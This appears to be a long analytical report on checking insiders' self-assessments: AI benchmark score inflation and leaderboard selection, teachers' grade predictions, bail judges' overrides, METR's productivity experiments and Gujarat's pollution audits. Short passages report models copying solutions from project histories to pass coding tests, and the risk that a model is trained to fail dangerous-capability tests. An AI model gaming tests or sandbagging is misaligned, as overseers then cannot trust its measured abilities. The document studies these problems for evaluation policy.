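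Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose writer also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, lists several changes in how Anthropic ran that benchmark. The company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 but removed a planning tool. It later averaged scores over 5 attempts, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used only 477 tasks because it had trouble running the others.

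Leaving out 23 tasks could raise a score from 70% to 73.4% if the model would have failed all of them, but the real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, and its *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another version of the test from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Eight developers' scores, run again

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published GPQA Diamond score with the score from its own test. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

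| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

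None of the gaps is statistically significant. But Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a single developer would have had to inflate its score by about four to six points for its gap to be significant.

Pooling the eight gaps gives a more sensitive test. They average +0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1, so the 95% interval is roughly −1.2 to +2.5. Average inflation of five points is therefore very unlikely, but one or two points could go unnoticed. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, the average gap is +1.1.

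The standard errors may also be too large for judging the gaps. They are about the size you would expect from chance in which 198 questions are on the test. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so this chance affects both scores and largely cancels out of the gap. The spread among the seven gaps without Mistral implies a standard error of only about 0.4 for their average of 1.1, which would make that average statistically significant. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, and a one-point gap does not require dishonesty, since a developer knows which settings suit its model.

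A larger comparison from 2026 found an even smaller gap. According to its methodology page, *How We Built This*, developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher than outside testers' scores. But only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with its method. The project also set aside extreme gaps as possible data-entry errors, which could hide the worst exaggerations.

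Both comparisons cover scores that outsiders can check. GPQA Diamond is public and easy to run, so a developer that invented a score would probably be caught within days. Developers may be accurate here partly because they expect a check, like the trial doctors whose scans a central reviewer would read again. The comparisons provide little evidence about developers' accuracy on tests that only they can run.

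An outside tester can also be less accurate than the developer. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post by gu-log, gives GPT-5.1's score as 76.3% according to OpenAI and 68% with Epoch's scaffold. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised the limits on how much text models could process, and the models' scores improved significantly. A regulator that trusted the earlier reruns would have accused some developers of inflating their scores, when part of the gap came from its own tester's mistake.

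### Choosing which scores to show

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by publishing only the good ones. Suppose two equally capable models take 20 tests, and their scores on each test typically differ by three points either way by chance. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by 3.6 points on average. Rerunning those five tests on the same questions could confirm every score.

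Developers have a lot of freedom to choose which benchmarks they report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared with a single model. Even the most popular one, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models.

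This doesn't prove that the developers hid bad results. A company that sells a coding tool has good reason to highlight coding tests, and it may create a benchmark because nobody else has measured what its customers need. But readers can't tell whether the company chose its tests for reasons like these or to make its product look better unless they see the scores it left out.

Comparisons with rival models are often weak too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only eight reran the rival models under the same conditions, while 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Even if both scores are accurate, a developer may exaggerate the difference by carefully tuning its own test and copying an older score for its competitor.

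### Many private entries on a public leaderboard

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish the best. Users of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The leaderboard calculates each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

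Choosing the version with the highest score also favors versions that got lucky. If 27 identical versions are scored with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice, the versions also differ in quality. If their true quality varies by about 10 points too, the winner will score about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will be due to luck.

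Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Their simulations of the effect are also inconsistent, with one passage giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another giving about 50 points from 20.

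Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our response* that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. It also said that any developer could test several versions, that the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

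The last point is fair, since half of the gain in the example is real. But a developer who chooses the highest score also exploits chance differences between identical copies. New votes solve much of the problem. If the winner had 2,000 votes during testing and gets 18,000 more after release, only a tenth of the half due to luck remains. However, a launch gets most of its publicity before those votes arrive. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

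The operators had first replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The software blogger Simon Willison objected that this ignored the central problem, since companies could still release whichever model scored best and keep the others secret.

The model ranked on a leaderboard sometimes differs slightly from the one people can use. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, which surprised users who had found it worse than lower-ranked models. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

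### Learning the test

Models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) tested whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could be made to recite material from the benchmark. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model produced both when given only a task's identification number.

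Developers may train a model on the test answers without meaning to, because the tasks come from public projects that many developers use for training. Rerunning the test can't correct for this, because the training inflates the model's score no matter who runs the test.

Faulty tasks make some scores too low and others too high. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that solved every task in the benchmark except the faulty ones would score about 84%, so a much higher score could be a sign of memorised answers.

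OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too. The best models' score had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. If the estimate is right, solving every sound task would earn only about 70%, so at least about ten of those 80 points would have come from broken tasks. Some tests were too lenient, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

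A developer can also train a model for a particular kind of test without using the test's questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators objected that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

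Even a score achieved without cheating can overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the software projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since better instructions might have helped.

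### When a low score is good news

Developers also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. On these tests, a low score is reassuring, and the most worrying mistake is to underestimate the model. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or a broken tool. People who want to misuse the model can fix such problems later. METR (2024) therefore recommended measuring what a model can do with some enhancement, since people may modify a stolen model or find better ways to prompt it.

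Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives several examples of weak testing:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
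- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models on part of another AI research test. METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

These errors are far larger than the gaps in Epoch's table, but they don't show how large the typical error is. Stein-Perlman chose the examples because they were bad, and wrote that public information did not allow a systematic analysis. Better testing also confirmed Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, though Meta's original test could not have shown this.

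Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes developers for not explaining how their results supported their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded, without saying why, that the model fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned "thresholds" for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. The criticism concerns reports from the first half of 2025, and METR has since reviewed some of Anthropic's later risk conclusions with access to internal evidence.

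AI developers benefit from high scores on product benchmarks and low scores on tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a faulty tool makes a model fail a fifth of its tasks. If the test is for a product launch, the disappointed team looks for the cause and fixes it. If the test is for dangerous abilities, the low score means the company can release the model without costly safeguards, and nobody has much reason to look for a fault. The company can end up, without anyone lying, with a high score in its advertising and a low one in its safety report.

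The number of attempts a model is given may be an example. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts, and later eight, for some of its mathematics scores. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. The higher cost of running research tasks may be an innocent reason, but a regulator could ask developers to justify such differences.

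Developers' incentives are not always clear-cut, since a company may want investors to think that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. Baack and colleagues argue that developers' choice of benchmarks already encourages this impression. Still, if a regulator took a point off every developer's score based on its experience with public benchmarks, it would make an underestimate of danger worse. To check a low danger score, the regulator needs outside testers who try to get the highest score they can. They should also use some tasks the developer hasn't seen, because METR warned that a developer could train a model to fail the tasks in a known test.

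## Expert judgement compared with statistical formulas

In cancer trials and benchmark tests, a second reader or a second test checks the insider's assessment. A central assessor can also put the facts of a case into a statistical formula and see whether the formula predicts better than the person who knows the case. If it does, the assessor still has to decide whether that person may overrule the formula.

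Most research comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas concerns psychologists, hiring managers and judges, who don't own or sell what they assess. Their errors come mainly from the difficulty of the task. An insider with something to gain can make the same errors and also has a reason to skew the assessment in one direction.

### Meehl's question

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician who weighs information case by case predicts better than a formula that weighs the same information the same way every time. He was comparing ways of combining information, not collecting it, so the formula can include a psychologist's impression of a patient's mood, recorded as a number.

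Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, and in all but one the formula did about as well or better. Decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 studies. Grove and four other psychologists published a meta-analysis of them in 2000. Depending on the method of comparison, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the person in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were about equal. On average, the formula was about 10% more accurate.

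That is a modest advantage, and in many of the studies the two methods did about equally well. A tie still favours the formula for a regulator, because a formula is cheap to run and gives the same answer whoever benefits.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor says he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. A formula is unlikely to include broken legs because they are too rare.

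Most unusual facts change the odds much less than a broken leg does. If a bad cold lowers the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to 60%, the best prediction is still that the professor will go. Suppose a friend overrules the formula on 12 evenings, two because of a broken leg and ten because of colds, deadlines or bad moods that each lower the chance to 60%. The friend will be right on both broken-leg evenings and on about four of the other ten. The formula would also have been right on about six of the 12, so the friend does no better overall, because the two correct predictions gained on the broken-leg evenings are lost on the others.

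This can happen because almost every case has some unusual detail, and the person on the spot notices it. The two broken legs are also much easier to remember than the six evenings when the professor went out despite a cold.

### Predicting A levels from earlier exams

Wyness, Macmillan and colleagues (2022), in *Grade expectations*, tested whether a formula could predict A-level grades better than teachers do. They used the records of 238,898 students who took A levels in 2008. For each A-level subject, they estimated a formula from students' grades in 57 GCSE subjects and their total GCSE points. They also tried a machine-learning method called a random forest, which built 2,000 decision trees from random samples of the data and took the trees' most common prediction as the grade.

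The first method predicted the total of a student's best three grades correctly for 27% of students, and the random forest for 26%. Adding gender, ethnicity, family background or school made almost no difference. Teachers had got 16% right in a later group of university applicants, as Murphy and Wyness (2020), in *Minority report*, also reported. (The university's press release, Vinter's *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'* (2020), described the improvement as one in five to one in four.)

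The two groups are not quite comparable. The 2008 students took their exams before the A* existed, which made their grades easier for the formula to predict. But the 2008 group included everyone with an A level, not only university applicants, and grades in such a mixed group are harder to predict.

The formula seems to have been no better than teachers at predicting single grades. It got just under half of them right, while teachers got 52% right in 2009, also before the A* was introduced. But teachers' predictions that year were too high six times as often as too low, while the formula's were too high about 30% of the time and too low about 20%. Errors in the same direction add up over three subjects instead of cancelling out, so the formula's better totals may come mostly from its smaller bias. If so, simply lowering teachers' predictions might have worked about as well.

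Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every grade would often be wrong. Suppose that each of a student's three grades independently has a 50% chance of being a B and a 25% chance each of being an A or a C. The forecaster would predict BBB and get the total grade points right only 31% of the time. Some of the uncertainty comes from the exams themselves. In *Predicted grades and university admissions*, Corver objects to blaming the whole gap between predicted and actual grades on the predictions, and cites the then head of Ofqual, who told MPs in 2020 that grades are reliable to one grade either way.

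When an outcome is this hard to predict, replacing the forecaster helps little, and a wrong prediction is weak evidence about the person who made it. A regulator could instead stop relying on forecasts. The researchers prefer this approach and argue that universities should admit students on the grades they have achieved. Wyness also said that computer predictions should not replace teachers' predictions.

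The formula also shared an unfairness found in teachers' predictions. Among students who went on to get AAB or better, it predicted at least two grades too low in total for 23% of those at non-selective state schools, compared with 11% at grammar and private schools. The formula uses no teacher's opinion, so this supports the view that teachers underpredict some poorer high achievers because they rely on GCSEs, not because they are prejudiced. Wyness and colleagues suggest that these students' results change more between 16 and 18. A teacher might know which of them are improving quickly, but the study had no teacher predictions for the same students, so it could not test combining such predictions with the formula.

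### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In real workplaces, people usually see the formula's answer and then decide for themselves. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked.

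The researchers measured success mainly by how long people stayed. Half left within about three months, after several weeks of paid training, so short stays were expensive. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant instead of a green one, or a red applicant instead of a yellow or green one. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

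Managers were not randomly assigned their exception rates, so other explanations are possible. A manager may have hired a yellow applicant because every green one turned the job down, and the data do not include job offers. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have chosen faster workers who would leave sooner, but the researchers found no sign of this where they had data on output per hour.

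Managers sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired that person in a later month. Greens hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overruling the test was therefore most clearly a mistake when managers chose reds, the applicants it rated lowest.

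Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs or where people work in teams. The managers they studied also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. A simple points formula scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended jail for anyone with a 6. Judges released 54% of the defendants the formula recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

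A judge may overrule the formula just because she is generally stricter or more lenient. To separate this tendency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked how many of those 80 missed a court date or were arrested again, and how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have.

The second number is hard to find because some of those 80 were in jail, where they could do neither. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results show roughly how that group behaves. The researchers estimated the rest from the trend across judges.

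For every 1,000 defendants the judges released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested again than would have if the formula had chosen whom to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. But 10% beat the formula, so some people can recognise exceptional cases that it gets wrong.

The better and worse judges overruled the formula about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts outside the formula. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the highly predictive warnings that court staff had added to the file, such as a threat to a witness. They also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.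 In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race.

The researchers also built a statistical model of each group that predicted its decisions from the facts the formula used. The better judges were more accurate than their model, but the worse judges were less accurate than theirs. The model of the worse judges weighed the facts as they usually did, but consistently, so whatever else they were responding to was mostly noise.

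### What formulas get wrong

A formula learns to predict the outcomes that were recorded. New arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so people in a heavily policed area may get higher scores for the same behaviour. A formula that predicts arrests will also look better in a study that measures success by arrests. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, so uneven policing probably doesn't explain why most judges did worse than the formula.

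Letting people overrule a biased formula does not reliably make decisions fairer. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. But judges followed the recommendations unevenly, and the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the best judges, a small minority, were both fairer and more accurate than the formula.

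Formulas also fail when conditions change, as loan-default models did when lending changed. A formula estimated from the 2008 exams could never predict an A*, because that grade did not yet exist. Teachers would have known about it well before it appeared in any results. But a change like this affects every case at once, so the right response is to suspend or re-estimate the formula rather than let thousands of teachers each make their own adjustment.

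The third objection is that many assessments have no suitable records from which to build a formula. Wyness and colleagues had 639,298 A-level results, and the hiring test came from a company that could match applicants' answers to their later performance. A regulator of AI models sees only a few new models from each developer a year, and these may differ from earlier models in the ways that matter. Meehl's comparison is of little use there because there is no formula to compare with the expert.

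### When to allow an override

Overrides make most sense when the person making them knows a specific fact that the formula lacks, others can check that fact, and it is strong enough to reverse the prediction. "The applicant has lost her work permit" meets this test, but "she seemed unreliable in the interview" does not. The person should also gain nothing from the change. A school that wants higher grades for its students will report many exceptional circumstances for those with low predictions and few for those with high ones. Limiting the number of overrides would force people with such an interest to save them for the clearest cases.

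The record of each override should include the formula's prediction, the reason for overruling it and the eventual result. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling a yes-or-no prediction helps if the override is right more than half the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time would need about 100 overrides to show skill clearly. The average bail judge made about 110 in almost three and a half years, and roughly half of those put someone in jail, so there was no result to check. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the skilled judges.

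A regulator will learn faster by pooling the records of many people and checking their reasons against outcomes. If judges release some defendants because they have a place in drug treatment, and those defendants usually turn up in court, the formula should include drug treatment. If an out-of-state address doesn't help predict whether defendants turn up, judges should stop using it as a reason.

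Scrutiny without such checks may only make people more cautious. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour.

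## Randomised experiments on self-reports and paid auditors

A programmer who says that AI halved the time she spent on a task can only estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Researchers can check such estimates for a group of programmers by randomly choosing which tasks allow AI. Apart from AI use, the two sets of tasks should differ only by chance, so the difference in average time shows AI's effect.

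Random assignment can also test a regulator's rules. If a lottery assigns half of a group of insiders to new rules and their reports become more accurate than the other half's, the new rules are the likely cause.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participating programmers had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

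Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided which tasks allowed AI. The programmers completed 136 tasks on which they could use any AI tools or none, and 110 on which they could not use generative AI. Afterwards they estimated how much AI had changed their speed. The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

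| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured time | 119 minutes |

AI made the tasks take 19% longer, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20%. The predictions of 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts were even further off, although the experts knew how the study worked and the researchers offered them $50 or more for an accurate prediction. A central assessor who replaced the programmers' judgement with the experts' would have made the error larger.

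The sample was only sixteen people, and the 95% interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). But even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' later estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable, so the evidence that they misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown.

The programmers were much better at other judgements. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings. The hours they reported seem reliable too. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they could not observe.

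The recordings suggest why AI might have felt faster. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One programmer said working with AI "felt like less effort", which is easy to mistake for less time, although another noticed no difference in effort. Some exit interviews took place weeks after the last task, so fading memories may also have contributed.

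People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which programmers from a freelance marketplace all did the same short task. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. If a regulator had marked down every such estimate because of METR's experiment, it would have made the Copilot estimate less accurate.

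### Why the slowdown is history

AI tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and found that both coding assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity. The gains in finished software were smaller, partly because colleagues took longer to review code that agents helped write.

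METR tried to measure the change with a second experiment, which began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it did not work. The experiment had 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both 95% intervals included zero.

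The larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would cut her total from 38 hours to 20. If she keeps the tenth task out of the experiment because she might have to do it by hand, the measured saving will be zero. METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than those it measured. Reported hours had also become less reliable, because some programmers worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

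In a newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants could use AI. They had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Giving everyone AI removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but it means the experiment measures one model's advantage over another, not the effect of having AI.

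Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's guesses about how they would work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both could be true, as in METR's example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data, which would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to her project.

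Some answers seemed exaggerated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment. They may also have overcorrected and understated their gains, or have jobs in which AI helps less.

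METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. The advice matters because Anthropic has cited surveys of its own staff, some with fewer than 20 people, in its reports on new models. Managers might be less biased, but they are further from the work, and in the 2025 experiment outsiders gave less accurate estimates than the programmers did.

Nobody knows whether the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement still exists, because the second experiment could not measure AI's effect reliably. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that the reported effects of AI coding assistants are often positive but depend on how researchers measure and report them. The reason for the gap remains, since programmers still can't see how long a task would have taken without AI. This may be even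 harder to judge for those who have spent a year always working with it.

A correction based on the 2025 gap between forecasts and results could now do a lot of harm. That year, tasks done with AI took about 57% longer than programmers had forecast (119 minutes instead of 76, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI). If a programmer today correctly forecasts that AI will cut her time by 24%, the same correction would change her forecast to a 19% slowdown.

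### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had more to gain from a wrong answer than METR's programmers did. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test new rules for these auditors. Under the old rules, many industrial plants had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution in the plant's air and water emissions.

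The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. An auditor could lose the client by reporting violations and gain more work through a reputation for leniency. The regulator could ban auditors for false reports, but there was very little checking. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

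Duflo and colleagues paid engineering colleges to repeat auditors' pollution measurements at the same places. The legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

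Accurate readings could also cluster just below a limit if plants cut their pollution just enough to comply, but the colleges would then have found the same cluster. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

### Changing who pays and who checks

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

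1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This was enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

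The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

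Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

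The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment did not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, because auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to make up readings. Random checks alone might also have been weak, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

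### Honest mistakes and profitable ones

Fines for inaccurate estimates would probably not have helped METR's programmers, because they did not know they were wrong. The economists and machine-learning experts could earn money by being accurate, and their estimates were still worse than the programmers'. The programmers needed better information about how long their work took without AI. The auditors in Gujarat could have measured pollution accurately all along, and they reported it accurately much more often once they earned more by being accurate than by being lenient.

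A regulator that doesn't know which problem it has could run a similar experiment by telling a random half of insiders that it will check a fifth of their reports and reward accuracy. If their reports improve, at least some of the error came from bad incentives or a lack of effort. If nothing changes and the rewards are large enough to matter, the insiders probably can't do better, and the regulator should consider statistical correction or re-measurement. Such an experiment could help show how much of the optimism in teachers' grade predictions is deliberate.

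Gujarat's rules depended on colleges being able to repeat a measurement within days, which is possible for AI benchmark scores but not for estimates of catastrophic risk. Random assignment would also be harder where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. In every market they knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the borrower pays them.

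The Gujarat experiment was much larger than METR's, but it lasted only two years and most of the plants made textiles. Over a longer period, auditors might start to collude with the colleges that check them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. A regulator that seldom acts on bad reports would pay for the same checks but should expect much smaller benefits.

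## Natural experiments: banks' risk models and issuer-paid credit ratings

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose which plants in Gujarat came under the new audit rules. Bank supervisors don't assign capital rules at random, but they sometimes change the rules for some loans earlier than for others. Economists call this a *natural experiment* because they can compare the two groups of loans almost as they would in a planned trial. The evidence is weaker than from random assignment, since the loans that came first may have differed from the rest in other ways.

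### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank that uses its own models must estimate the probability that each corporate borrower will default within a year. The regulators' formula turns that probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the risk-weighted loan. Under Germany's standard method, the weight on an unsecured loan to an ordinary company was 100%, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital.

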